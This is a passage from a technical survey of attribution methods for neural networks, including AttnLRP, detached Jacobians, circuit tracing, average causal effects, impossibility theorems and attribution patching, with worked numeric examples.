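AttnLRP had the best result in each column, but for different reasons. On the image transformer, the γ-rule in the linear layers accounts for nearly all the improvement, and propagating relevance through the softmax adds only 0.13. The gap on Mixtral (0.50 against 0.96) is far larger than on Flan-T5-XL (0.91 against 0.94), which has only standard attention layers. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to Mixtral's expert layers, which choose subnetworks with an extra softmax and weight their signals nonlinearly. AttnLRP did worse on Mixtral than a method that suppresses attention to one token at a time (0.72 against 0.83) when the measure was the overlap between all positively scored tokens and the correct answer.

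AttnLRP scores can also be used to find neurons to manipulate. When the language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", AttnLRP gave high relevance to a neuron that responded to sentences about cold. Switching this neuron off and strongly amplifying another, which responded to sweets, made the model continue with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This confirms what the second neuron does, but it is weaker evidence about the scores, since amplifying that neuron enough might produce mentions of candy in many sentences.

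AttnLRP takes two forward passes and one backward pass if it stores only some of the activations, while removing tokens one at a time takes a forward pass per token. Averaging AttnLRP scores over a dataset is therefore practical. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) averages scores this way for forecasting models, using the mean absolute score of each input as a stand-in for its mean squared derivative, which is close to the quantity the ecologists used. Relevance patching, covered in a later section, uses LRP rules of this kind to estimate the results of interventions.

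### An exact linear map at one input

With enough internal quantities held fixed, an entire language model becomes linear. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, detached the normalisation denominators, the attention weights and the nonlinear part of each MLP's activation function. Because the models he used have no biases in their linear layers, nothing is left over, and the output vector for the next token is

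y = Σᵢ Jᵢ · xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and Jᵢ is a matrix of derivatives computed with those parts detached. Golden calls the set of matrices the detached Jacobian. He tested it on six families of open-weight models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, at sizes up to 70 billion parameters. In 32-bit arithmetic the map reproduced the output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶. The ordinary Jacobian didn't reproduce it.

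The linearised map can match the network exactly at one input and still predict its output poorly at others. Swish, the activation function in Qwen 3, multiplies z by a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 1 it outputs 0.73. Holding the sigmoid fixed gives the line 0.73z, which is exact at z = 1 but predicts 1.46 at z = 2, where the actual value is 1.76. The ordinary tangent at z = 1 predicts 1.66. The frozen line conserves the output because it passes through the origin and the current point, but its slope at that point differs from Swish's.

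Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian is extremely different a short distance from the input. He considers this less of a problem for language models, because their inputs are always token embeddings and never the points in between. But people often want an explanation to show what would happen if a word were different. Changing a word moves the input a long way, and the detached Jacobian is not guaranteed to be accurate there.

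More than one linear map can also reproduce the output exactly. Llama's MLPs multiply two signals together, and Golden holds one of them fixed. Holding the other fixed would be just as exact but give a different map. Even without looking inside the model, one can write down the matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx), which maps a single nonzero vector x exactly to y. The tiny error therefore confirms that the code is correct, but the reason to prefer this map has to be what it reveals.

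To examine that, Golden decomposed each matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by strength, and looked up the tokens closest to each direction. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few pairs dominated. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which predicted "Golden", these pairs corresponded to words such as "bridge", "Marin" and "Oakland", while those in the early layers were unintelligible. When he applied a matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" to unrelated prompts, Qwen 3 8B completed "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". These pilot examples show that the matrix carries a concept that can be used on other inputs, but they don't show that it accurately predicts the model's response.

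Anthropic researchers took a different approach in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, which replaces all the layers after layer ℓ with one matrix,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same or a later position. The average runs over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an internal vector by this matrix and converting the result to token scores gives a list of words that the vector tends, on average, to make the model produce. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an instruction to count to five while introspecting, the lens picked out "halfway" and "done" although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

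These are ordinary derivatives, with nothing held fixed. The paper also reports a variant with frozen attention patterns, which gave the same qualitative results. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, so the lens describes what a vector usually does, not how much each cause contributed to a particular output. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

### Linear effects between features

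Token scores show which words mattered but not the intermediate steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used frozen attention to trace these steps in Anthropic's models. They first trained a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept, such as "the first letter of this word". Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts.

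To explain a particular prompt, they build a local replacement model. It adds back the transcoder's errors as constants and copies the attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original run. Its output then matches the original exactly, and the only nonlinearities left are the thresholds at which features switch on. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A = a_s · w,

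where a_s is the source's activation and w is the derivative of the target's input with respect to it, with everything nonlinear held fixed. This is gradient × input applied between features. The effects on a target add up to its total input, before the threshold.

For example, suppose a feature on an earlier token has an activation of 4, the frozen attention weight between the two positions is 0.75, and the rest of the path multiplies the signal by 0.5. Its effect on the target is 4 · 0.75 · 0.5 = 1.5. In an attribution graph, each such effect is an arrow between features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. With their default settings, pruning cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20 per cent.

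In one case, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to features that promote "DAG". "National" had almost no effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influenced where the model attended, which the graph can't represent.

They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation because it may respond differently from the original model once something changes. The error terms make the two models' outputs match by construction, so the match is not evidence that the models work in the same way. They therefore changed features in the original model and checked whether other features and the output responded as predicted from the graph. The responses generally agreed qualitatively with the predictions, with some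 deviations. The open-source library *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* includes demonstrations of the method for Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

### Why the attention went where it did

An explanation that freezes attention can omit the part of the computation that most needs explaining. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph contains a strong arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which indicates that the model copied the word but doesn't explain why it attended to that word and not another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

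The remedy starts from the matching score before the softmax, which is the dot product of the query vector and the key vector. If each vector is a sum of features, multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair of query and key features. A query with two features and a key with three give six such terms, plus others for biases and for the parts of the vectors that the features don't capture. Together, the terms add up exactly to the matching score. For each arrow in the graph, the method also records how much each attention head contributed, so that researchers know which heads to examine.

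In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", only where these heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. They had to change roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all the heads to get this result, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. This suggests that other heads normally compensate when some stop attending. An explanation with frozen attention can't include this compensation.

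The method also helped explain how the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph showed only that the model answered "B" because of the letter "B" in the list of options. The new terms showed heads attending to features that marked an answer as correct. Moving these features to a different option changed the model's answer.

The decomposition explains matching scores, but each attention weight also depends on the scores at other positions. In the two-token example, the first token has a matching score of 1.10 and a weight of 0.75. If the second token's score rose from 0 to 1.10, the first token's weight would fall to 0.5. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms at every position but have to look for this effect by hand. Many models also encode position by rotating the queries and keys, so information about word order can affect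 the weights without appearing in any feature. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) likewise identifies positional attribution as what LRP for transformers lacks.

### When a component changes

The normalisation example shows that a conserving score can differ from the effect of removing an input. At (3, 4), setting x₁ to zero lowers the first output from 0.6 to 0, an effect of 0.6. Setting x₂ to zero shortens the vector and so raises the same output to 1, an effect of −0.4.

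| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the input | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Denominator held fixed | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gradient × input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |

Holding the denominator fixed gives the exact effect of x₁ but captures none of the effect of x₂. Gradient × input understates the effect of x₁ but is nearly exact for x₂. Its total error is smaller, 0.23 compared with 0.4, although its scores sum to zero. For small enough changes, the ordinary gradient is always at least as accurate as the fixed-denominator method, because it is the function's slope.

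Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error caused by holding the final LayerNorm's denominator fixed in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). They first estimated each attention head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the denominator fixed. They then measured the true direct effect by subtracting the head's contribution from the final residual stream and recomputing the denominator. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49 per cent of the average size of the true effects, with a 95 per cent interval of 30 to 66 per cent.

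To confirm the cause, Baroni and colleagues replaced every LayerNorm in the model with a version that divides by a constant, fine-tuning the model as they went. The error fell to zero, compared with 58 per cent in a control model that received the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms. The modified models predict text slightly less well than the originals, and Baroni and colleagues warn that the two are similar but not identical internally. An explanation of the modified model can therefore be exact for these direct effects but only approximate for GPT-2.

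## Using a Taylor expansion to estimate the causal effect of an input

The methods described so far use Taylor terms to divide one prediction among its inputs or internal components. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, instead used a Taylor expansion to estimate how a network's output would change, on average, if someone set one input to a chosen value.

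### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables and functions in which each function computes one variable from its direct causes. A feedforward network fits this description because each layer is a function of the layer below. Substituting these functions into one another removes the hidden layers and leaves a single function f from the inputs to the output.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what normally determines it, and recomputes everything that depends on it. In Judea Pearl's notation, do(a = 3) means setting a to 3. This differs from selecting the cases where a happens to be 3. For example, suppose a network computes ab and the average of b over the data is 4. A hidden common cause makes a and b high together, so b averages 4.5 in the cases where a is 3. The average output in those cases is 3 · 4.5 = 13.5. Setting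 a to 3 in every case leaves b unchanged, so the average output is 3 · 4 = 12.

The average causal effect (ACE) of setting input i to α is

ACE = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline,

where the first term is the average output after the intervention. For an input that can only be 0 or 1, the baseline is usually the average output when the input is set to 0. For continuous inputs, Chattopadhyay and colleagues average the first term over the input's whole range, treating every value as equally likely. If a ranges from 0 to 4 in the example, the average output 4α has a mean of 8 over that range. The effect of setting a to 3 is therefore 12 − 8 = 4.

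This effect averages over b, so it is 4 whatever b is in a particular case. But the derivative of ab with respect to a is b, so it is 5 when b = 5 and 100 when b = 100.

### Estimating the average with a second-order expansion

Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the inputs don't cause one another, although hidden factors may influence several of them at once. In their example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, but painting over one part of an image doesn't change the rest. Under this assumption, setting one input leaves the distribution of the others unchanged.

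The direct way to find the average output is to replace xᵢ with α in every training example, run the network on each and average the results. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that this takes too long and that the average would be unreliable with many inputs. Computing time is the stronger objection, because the standard error of an average over n independent examples is the standard deviation of the outputs divided by √n, however many inputs there are. With 10,000 examples and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is only 0.01.

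Their faster method expands f around a vector μ, which has α in position i and the training mean of every other input:

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + Σⱼ ∂f/∂xⱼ(μ) · (xⱼ − μⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼₖ(μ) · (xⱼ − μⱼ)(xₖ − μₖ).

The next step is to average both sides over the data, with xᵢ held at α. Each difference xⱼ − μⱼ averages to zero, so the first-order terms vanish. Each product of two differences averages to the covariance Cⱼₖ, which leaves

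E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼₖ(μ) · Cⱼₖ.

The double sum is the trace of the product of the Hessian and the covariance matrix. Row i and column i of the covariance matrix are zero because xᵢ no longer varies. The other covariances come from the training data, so a program needs to compute them only once.

Suppose a is set to 3 and b has a mean of 4 and a variance of 2. For f = ab, the second derivative with respect to b is zero, so the estimate is f(3, 4) = 12, which is exact. For f = ab², f(3, 4) is 3 · 16 = 48, the second derivative is 2a = 6, and the correction is ½ · 6 · 2 = 6. The total of 54 is also exact, because b² averages 16 + 2 = 18 and 3 · 18 = 54.

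Computing the whole Hessian is slow when there are many inputs, but the estimate needs only the trace. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write the covariance matrix as a sum of terms vᵣvᵣᵀ, where each vᵣ is an eigenvector multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The trace is then the sum of the second derivatives along the vectors vᵣ, and each of these is approximately

[ f(μ + εvᵣ) + f(μ − εvᵣ) − 2f(μ) ] / ε²

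for a small ε. In the ab² example, the only nonzero v is a step of √2 in b. The bracket equals 12ε², which gives a second derivative of 12 and again a correction of 6.

On a digit classifier with four hidden layers, this shortcut took 0.04 seconds per computation, compared with 3.04 seconds for the exact Hessian. The two values of the second-order term agreed almost perfectly. Because this comparison checks only how the term is computed, it doesn't show how close the second-order estimate comes to the actual average output.

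### Causal regressors

To avoid repeating the calculation for every new value of α, Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate the average output at evenly spaced values and fit a polynomial, which they call a causal regressor, to these estimates. They choose its degree by Bayesian model selection, and the uncertainty of the fit shows where more values are needed. Averaging the polynomial over the input's range gives the baseline. For ab, the estimates at a = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, so the causal regressor is the line 4α and the baseline is 8.

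They say other attribution methods cannot give this overview of the network's behaviour, but the regressor estimates the same curve as a partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. That plot also shows the average prediction for each value of one input, so only the Taylor estimate is new.

Recurrent networks that use their outputs as later inputs violate the assumption that inputs don't cause one another, because setting an input at one time step changes the inputs at later steps. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore set the input to α in every training sequence, run the network forwards, and compute the means and covariances from the resulting sequences. These runs already include most of the computation needed to average the outputs directly, so the expansion saves much less time here.

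### The gradient as an individual causal effect

The individual causal effect is the change in output when someone sets an input to α in one particular case. At (3, 5), setting a to 3.1 raises the product ab from 15 to 15.5, an effect of 0.5. Dividing by the change in a gives 5, the derivative with respect to a. In general, as ε approaches zero,

[ f(x with xᵢ + ε) − f(x) ] / ε → ∂f/∂xᵢ(x),

so a gradient is the individual causal effect of a tiny intervention, per unit of change.

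The gradient is related to the causal regressor through averaging. If setting xᵢ to α leaves the other inputs unchanged, the slope of the average output at α is the average of the derivatives with respect to xᵢ, taken at xᵢ = α. For ab, the derivative with respect to a is b, which averages 4, and the average output when a is set to α is 4α, a line with slope 4.

### Does integrated gradients mislead?

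Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the product ab to argue that integrated gradients gives biased scores. With a reference of (2, 2), the score for a is 3.5 at (3, 5) and 51 at (3, 100). They call this misleading because only b differs between the two inputs, so the whole difference in output is due to b.

They are right about the difference between the two inputs, but neither score measures it. Both scores are relative to (2, 2). Resetting a from 3 to 2 lowers the output by 5 when b is 5 and by 100 when b is 100, so it makes sense for a to score higher in the second case. Explaining the rise from 15 to 300 requires using (3, 5) as the reference for (3, 100). Integrated gradients then assigns 0 to a and all 285 to b.

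Setting a to 3 has an average causal effect of 4 for both inputs. This correctly describes the population but can't explain why one output is 15 and the other 300. The paper's criticism of the gradient has a similar flaw. At (5, 1000), the paper says that the second input contributes more to the product, although the derivative with respect to the first is larger. But setting either input to zero reduces the output from 5,000 to zero, so any ranking depends on the values we compare the inputs with.

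They also state that the average causal effect is sensitive to every input that matters, but this isn't always true, because averaging can cancel an input's effects. For example, the function a + b − 2ab is 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If b is 0 and 1 equally often, the average output is 0.5 whether a is set to 0 or to 1. The average causal effect of a is therefore zero, although switching a always changes the output.

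Comparing whole distributions instead of averages catches some of these cases. *Null importance* (2026) calls a feature causally null if no intervention on it changes the distribution of the outcome. Suppose a network computes ab, and b is −1 or 1 equally often. The average output is 0 for every a, but the output is always 0 when a is 0 and is −1 or 1 when a is 1, so a is not null. Now suppose the network computes a + b − 2ab, where a is 0 or 1 and b is 0 or 1 equally often. The output is then 0 or 1 equally often for either value of a, so even this criterion classifies a as null, and its influence is visible only in its effects on individual cases.

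### How the aim differs from deep Taylor decomposition

Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite Montavon and colleagues' method as an earlier use of Taylor expansions for explanation, but note that its goal was different.

| | Deep Taylor decomposition | Average causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Function expanded | The relevance of each neuron | The whole network |
| Expansion point | A root point for each neuron | The mean input, with xᵢ set to α |
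| First-order terms | Become the scores | Average to zero |
| Second-order terms | Left out | Correct the estimate |
| What the result describes | One prediction | An intervention, averaged over a population |
| Conservation | Required | Not required |

Conservation isn't required because average causal effects aren't shares of a total. Suppose the output is ab, where a varies independently and uniformly from 0 to 4 and b from 0 to 8. At (3, 5), the effect of a is 3 · 4 − 8 = 4 and the effect of b is 2 · 5 − 8 = 2. These effects add up to 6, but the output of 15 is 7 above its average of 8. The remaining 1 is the interaction (3 − 2)(5 − 4), which averages to zero over either input.

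The average causal effect also avoids the problem that Kindermans and colleagues exposed by shifting pixel values. The means and ranges shift with the data, so the effects stay the same.

### Where the second-order estimate fails

The derivation assumes smooth activation functions. The raw score of a ReLU network has a Hessian of zero almost everywhere, so the second-order correction vanishes, leaving only f(μ). The method then gives the output for the average input with one value changed, rather than the average output over the data.

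In the network ReLU(a + b), for example, a might range from −2 to 2 and b might be −2 or 2 equally often. With a set to 1, the outputs are 0 and 3, which average 1.5, but the expansion at (1, 0) gives 1. Subtracting the baseline does not always cancel the error. At a = 2, the actual effect is 1, but the estimated effect is 1.5 because the estimated baseline is 0.5 instead of 1. A softmax after the ReLU layers adds some curvature, but the expansion still misses any ReLU that switches on or off away from μ.

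The estimate can also be far off for smooth networks, especially when the mean lies between clusters of data. Suppose inputs a and b are either both 1 or both −1, equally often, and the network computes tanh(5(a + b)), where tanh is a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. With a set to 1, the output is about 1 when b is 1 and 0 when b is −1, so it averages about 0.5. The mean of b is 0, a value b never takes, and a second-order expansion around that mean estimates the average output as 0.995.

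This example also shows a problem with the average causal effect itself. The intervention combines a = 1 with b = −1, a pair that is absent from the training data, so half of the true average depends on how the network behaves on that unfamiliar input.

### Experiments on flowers, sequences and flights

Chattopadhyay and colleagues first trained a three-layer network on the Iris dataset, a set of measurements of three species of flower. The causal regressors showed that short, narrow petals favoured setosa, medium petals versicolor and large petals virginica. They also captured the opposite trend for sepal width. The ranges of petal width that favoured each species agreed with the thresholds in a decision tree trained on the same data.

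These results are plausible, but the test is easy because petal width alone almost separates the species. The network also used ReLUs, so if the curves describe its raw scores, the second-order correction contributed nothing to them.

The next test used sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. The first three numbers were close to 1 in one class and close to −1 in the other, and the rest were noise. A recurrent network with one hidden neuron learned to classify them with 98.94 per cent accuracy. The researchers then replaced each of the first three inputs with noise in turn and counted how many of a million predictions changed.

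| | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average causal effect | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Predictions changed | 1,956 | 9 | 0 |
| Test error (0.01059 with no replacement) | 0.01068 | 0.01072 | 0.01059 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues emphasise the third input. Replacing it changed no predictions, and their method gives it an average causal effect of zero, while integrated gradients gives it a positive score. This supports their method. But the causal scores seem to rank the second input above the first, although replacing the first changed over 200 times as many predictions. Integrated gradients ranks the first above the second, which is consistent with those counts.

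The test error agrees with the causal ranking, which makes the result harder to interpret. Nine changed predictions in a million can't raise an error rate by 0.00013, so the test error must measure something else or come from different sequences. The expansion may also have distorted the ranking, because averaging the two classes puts the first three inputs near 0, far from any real sequence, as in the tanh example. Replacing one input at a time is also a weak test when several carry the same information. Replacing even the first input changed only 0.2 per cent of the predictions, probably because the others usually still identified the class.

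The third experiment used flight data published by NASA. A recurrent network learned to predict how a flight would continue, and the researchers explained its prediction of sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. In one flight, the aircraft accelerated sharply on a slippery runway because the pilot couldn't brake in time. For this flight, the causal scores showed strong effects of sideways and forward acceleration, pitch and roll over the preceding seven seconds, but they showed no clear pattern for a normal flight. Integrated gradients gave similar maps for both flights.

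The flight data recorder report agreed with the causal map. However, the report describes what happened to the aircraft, not how the network made its prediction, and comparing two flights by eye provides limited evidence.

The clearest test used a network that generates images of digits from a set of controls. One group of controls selects the digit, so the researchers knew what those controls should do. Each had a positive effect on the pixels that make up its digit. Of the remaining controls, one rotated the digit, another changed its size and the rest had no visible effect. In this experiment the researchers averaged over random samples instead of using the Taylor expansion, so the results support the definition of the average causal effect but not the Taylor estimate of it.

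### Effects on the model and effects in the world

Changing the barometer reading given to a model that predicts rain changes the forecast but not the weather. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this precise by distinguishing the true features of an object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an intervention on the input changes only the entered numbers, so the forecast responds while the true features stay the same.

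This separation justifies averaging over the other inputs without conditioning on the chosen one. If someone sets the inputs in a group T to x_T and leaves the remaining inputs X_rest alone, then

E[y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[ f(x_T, X_rest) ],

where the average uses the ordinary distribution of X_rest. The only causal knowledge this requires is that the algorithm computes its output from its inputs. The true features may cause one another, or the outcome may cause them, without affecting the result. For effects on the model, the assumption that Chattopadhyay and colleagues make about the inputs therefore matters much less than it first appears, unless the model's own outputs become inputs.

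Janzing and colleagues used this argument to decide how Shapley values should treat absent inputs. They favour the marginal version, because the conditional version can give a score to an input the model doesn't use. They tested both on linear models, where they took the correct score of an input to be its coefficient times its difference from the mean. The marginal scores were more accurate on simulated data and on measurements from smartphones. But for a linear model, the marginal version gives this score by definition, apart from sampling error, so the case for it depends on the causal argument and not on the experiment.

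Sarpong and Commey give three examples, from published applied papers, of the unsupported causal claims they warn against:

- An input caused the prediction to be positive.
- Raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by that input's score.
- One input matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

Raising an input by one unit needn't change the prediction by that input's score. For the product ab at (3, 5), integrated gradients assigns a score of 3.5 to a, but raising a by one unit raises the output by 5. One can check this increase by running the model, but not a claim about the underlying phenomenon, which requires knowledge of how the data arose. Sarpong and Commey say that a causal interpretation needs a correct causal graph of the features. This is true of effects in the world, but Janzing and colleagues show that interpreting effects on the model's output doesn't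 require one.

### What a single score can't reveal

People often use attribution scores to predict what a model would do if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that many popular methods can't do this reliably. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy conservation and that, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, base each input's score only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions.

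The reason is easy to see with only one input, where the score has to be f(x) − f(r) regardless of how f behaves between r and x. The table compares three models at x = 1, with a reference of 0.

| Model | Score at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x everywhere | 1 | 1 |
| 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 1 | −1 |
| 11x − 5 up to x = 0.5, then x | 6 | 1 |

The first two models have the same score, but raising x increases one model's output and lowers the other's. The first and third behave identically near x = 1 but have different scores. A small ReLU network can compute any of them.

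Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to any number of inputs. They imagined a user who has only the scores and must decide which of two ways the model behaves near the input, such as whether its output rises or falls. If the model could be any sufficiently flexible network, no decision rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might not be as bad, so the researchers also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded how the output changed. In almost every experiment, integrated gradients and Shapley values did about as well as guessing at predicting which direction would raise the output and at identifying which inputs mattered. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data.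 On the images, where each input was a single pixel, every method did about as well as guessing.

The gradient does better partly because these questions are local. For a small enough change, it provably identifies whether an input affects the output, but it can fail for larger changes.

Their remedy is to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. If each random change has a 10 per cent chance of revealing that an input matters, 22 runs will find it with a probability of about 90 per cent. The number of runs needed grows quickly when inputs have to change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that the same reliability would take about 20,000 runs.

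The theorem doesn't apply directly to average causal effects, because they don't have to sum to any particular total. But a single average causal effect has the same weakness, since in a model with one input it is also the output minus a baseline. A causal regressor is more informative because it shows the average output at many values of the input. For the second model in the table, it would show the output falling as x increases past 0.5, provided the polynomial fits well.

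However, the regressor describes the average case. Suppose a model computes a score ab, where b averages 4. An applicant with b = −1 wants to raise their score. The regressor shows the score rising with a, but raising a would lower this applicant's score. Advising one person therefore requires running the model on that person's own data.

### Direct and indirect effects

A standard network has no connections between its inputs, so changing one can't change another. In the world, more schooling may lead to a better job, and both may raise a person's income. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, therefore combine the network with a causal graph of the features. They distinguish three effects of an input on the network's prediction:

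- The **controlled direct effect** holds all other inputs at chosen values.
- The **natural direct effect** holds the inputs that it influences at the values they would have under the baseline.
- The **total effect** lets those inputs respond.

For example, suppose a network predicts income as a + 3b, where a is schooling and b is job level, and in reality b = 2a. Raising a from 1 to 2 while b stays at 2 raises the prediction from 7 to 8, a direct effect of 1. If b also rises to 4, the prediction is 14, so the total effect is 7. The remaining 6 is the indirect effect through job level.

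Kancheti and colleagues use these definitions during training. An expert specifies the shape an effect should have, such as zero, always rising or U-shaped. Training then penalises differences between the network's derivative and the slope of that shape. The penalty can control the direct effect because the slope of the average output is the average of the individual derivatives. Kancheti and colleagues report that the method imposed the required shapes on twelve benchmark datasets without reducing accuracy.

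*Contrastive ACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also uses average causal effects in training, to shape the network rather than explain it. The method encourages a classifier's internal features to have similar effects for images of the same class and different effects for images of different classes, with the aim of making the classifier work better on unfamiliar kinds of images.

In *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) added trainable connections from each input to the inputs it causes, following a causal graph supplied by the user. Training alternates between learning to make predictions from the recorded inputs and learning to compute each caused input from its causes, with a penalty when the computed value differs from the recorded one. If schooling affects job level, for example, changing schooling then changes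 job level inside the network, so one can measure schooling's indirect effect on the prediction.

Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. With their definitions, this holds only if the inputs don't interact. If the network in the schooling example computes ab instead, the direct effect is 2 · 2 − 1 · 2 = 2 and the indirect effect is 1 · 4 − 1 · 2 = 2, but the total effect is 2 · 4 − 1 · 2 = 6. The missing 2 is again an interaction, which appears only when both inputs change.

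Their method also assumes nearly the opposite of what Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume about the data. It allows inputs to cause one another but rules out hidden common causes. If family wealth raises both schooling and job level but is missing from the data, the trained connection between schooling and job level will exaggerate the effect of schooling.

### Causal scores for inherited influence

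An input may also pass on influence that it inherited from another input. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a relay race, where a runner's late finish includes both the delay inherited from the previous runner and any delay the runner adds. The paper's method measures only what each input adds, by tracing variation in the network's output back to the independent noise behind each input.

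For example, suppose *b* equals *a* plus independent noise, and the network's output is *b*. If *a* has a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, the output has a variance of 5. The intrinsic contribution of *a* is 4 and that of *b* is 1. The average causal effect of *a* on the network's output would be zero, because the network doesn't use *a*. The intrinsic contributions add up to the variance of the output over the population rather than to one prediction. Divided by the total, they resemble Sobol indices, a standard way of dividing a model's variance among independent inputs.

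Recent papers again use causal graphs to explain single predictions. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) compares a prediction with the average prediction and aims to credit each feature for its own influence, both direct and through other features. It distinguishes this goal from estimating causal effects in a population.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) extends integrated gradients to features with known causal relationships. On synthetic data, its scores matched the true causal effects best and took far less computation than a causal version of Shapley values. On simulated and real single-cell data, it was also best at identifying the proteins that drove a cell's response, and it could handle thousands of genes.

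These results depend on having the right causal graph, which is hard to obtain for thousands of genes. Even in the small schooling example, omitting the link from schooling to job level would reduce the estimated total effect of schooling from 7 to 1.

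## Attribution patching: a linear estimate of interventions inside a network

An intervention can also change something inside a network, such as the output of one attention head. Researchers use such interventions to find a language model's circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task. Measuring the effect of every component takes too long in a large model, so they often estimate the effects with a first-order Taylor expansion and measure only the most promising ones. Anyone with access to the model can easily check an estimate by running the intervention and comparing the results.

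### Activation patching

Activation patching runs a model on two prompts, then repeats one of the runs with a single activation copied from the other. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, illustrates it with the indirect object identification task. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which changes the right answer to "John". The output measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

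Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run shows whether that activation is enough to restore the clean answer. Nanda copied the residual stream at each layer and position in turn. In the early layers, only the position of the second name mattered. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. The experiment shows where the model carries the information about the second name, but not what the model computes from that information.

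Copying from the corrupted run into the clean run shows instead whether the activation is necessary. The two directions can give different results. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, which are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. Copying one clean activation into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1. Copying one corrupted activation into the clean run changes nothing, because the other activation is still 1.

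Each patch requires a separate forward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes for one pair of prompts.

### One backward pass for every component

Let a be a component's activation in the run being changed, a′ its replacement from the other run, and M the output measure as a function of that activation. The true effect of the patch is M(a′) − M(a). Attribution patching replaces it with the first-order term,

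estimated effect = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a).

This is the usual first-order attribution score, applied to an internal activation, with the other run as the reference point.

Two forward passes record the activations for both prompts, and one backward pass computes the derivatives for every component at once. Nanda counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so the total is about four. In the GPT-2 XL example, this reduces the computation 30,000-fold.

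The estimates are also additive within a layer. The scores of the heads add up to the score of the whole attention layer, and the scores at each position add up to the score across all positions. Scores from different layers don't add up this way, because an earlier head may act through a later one.

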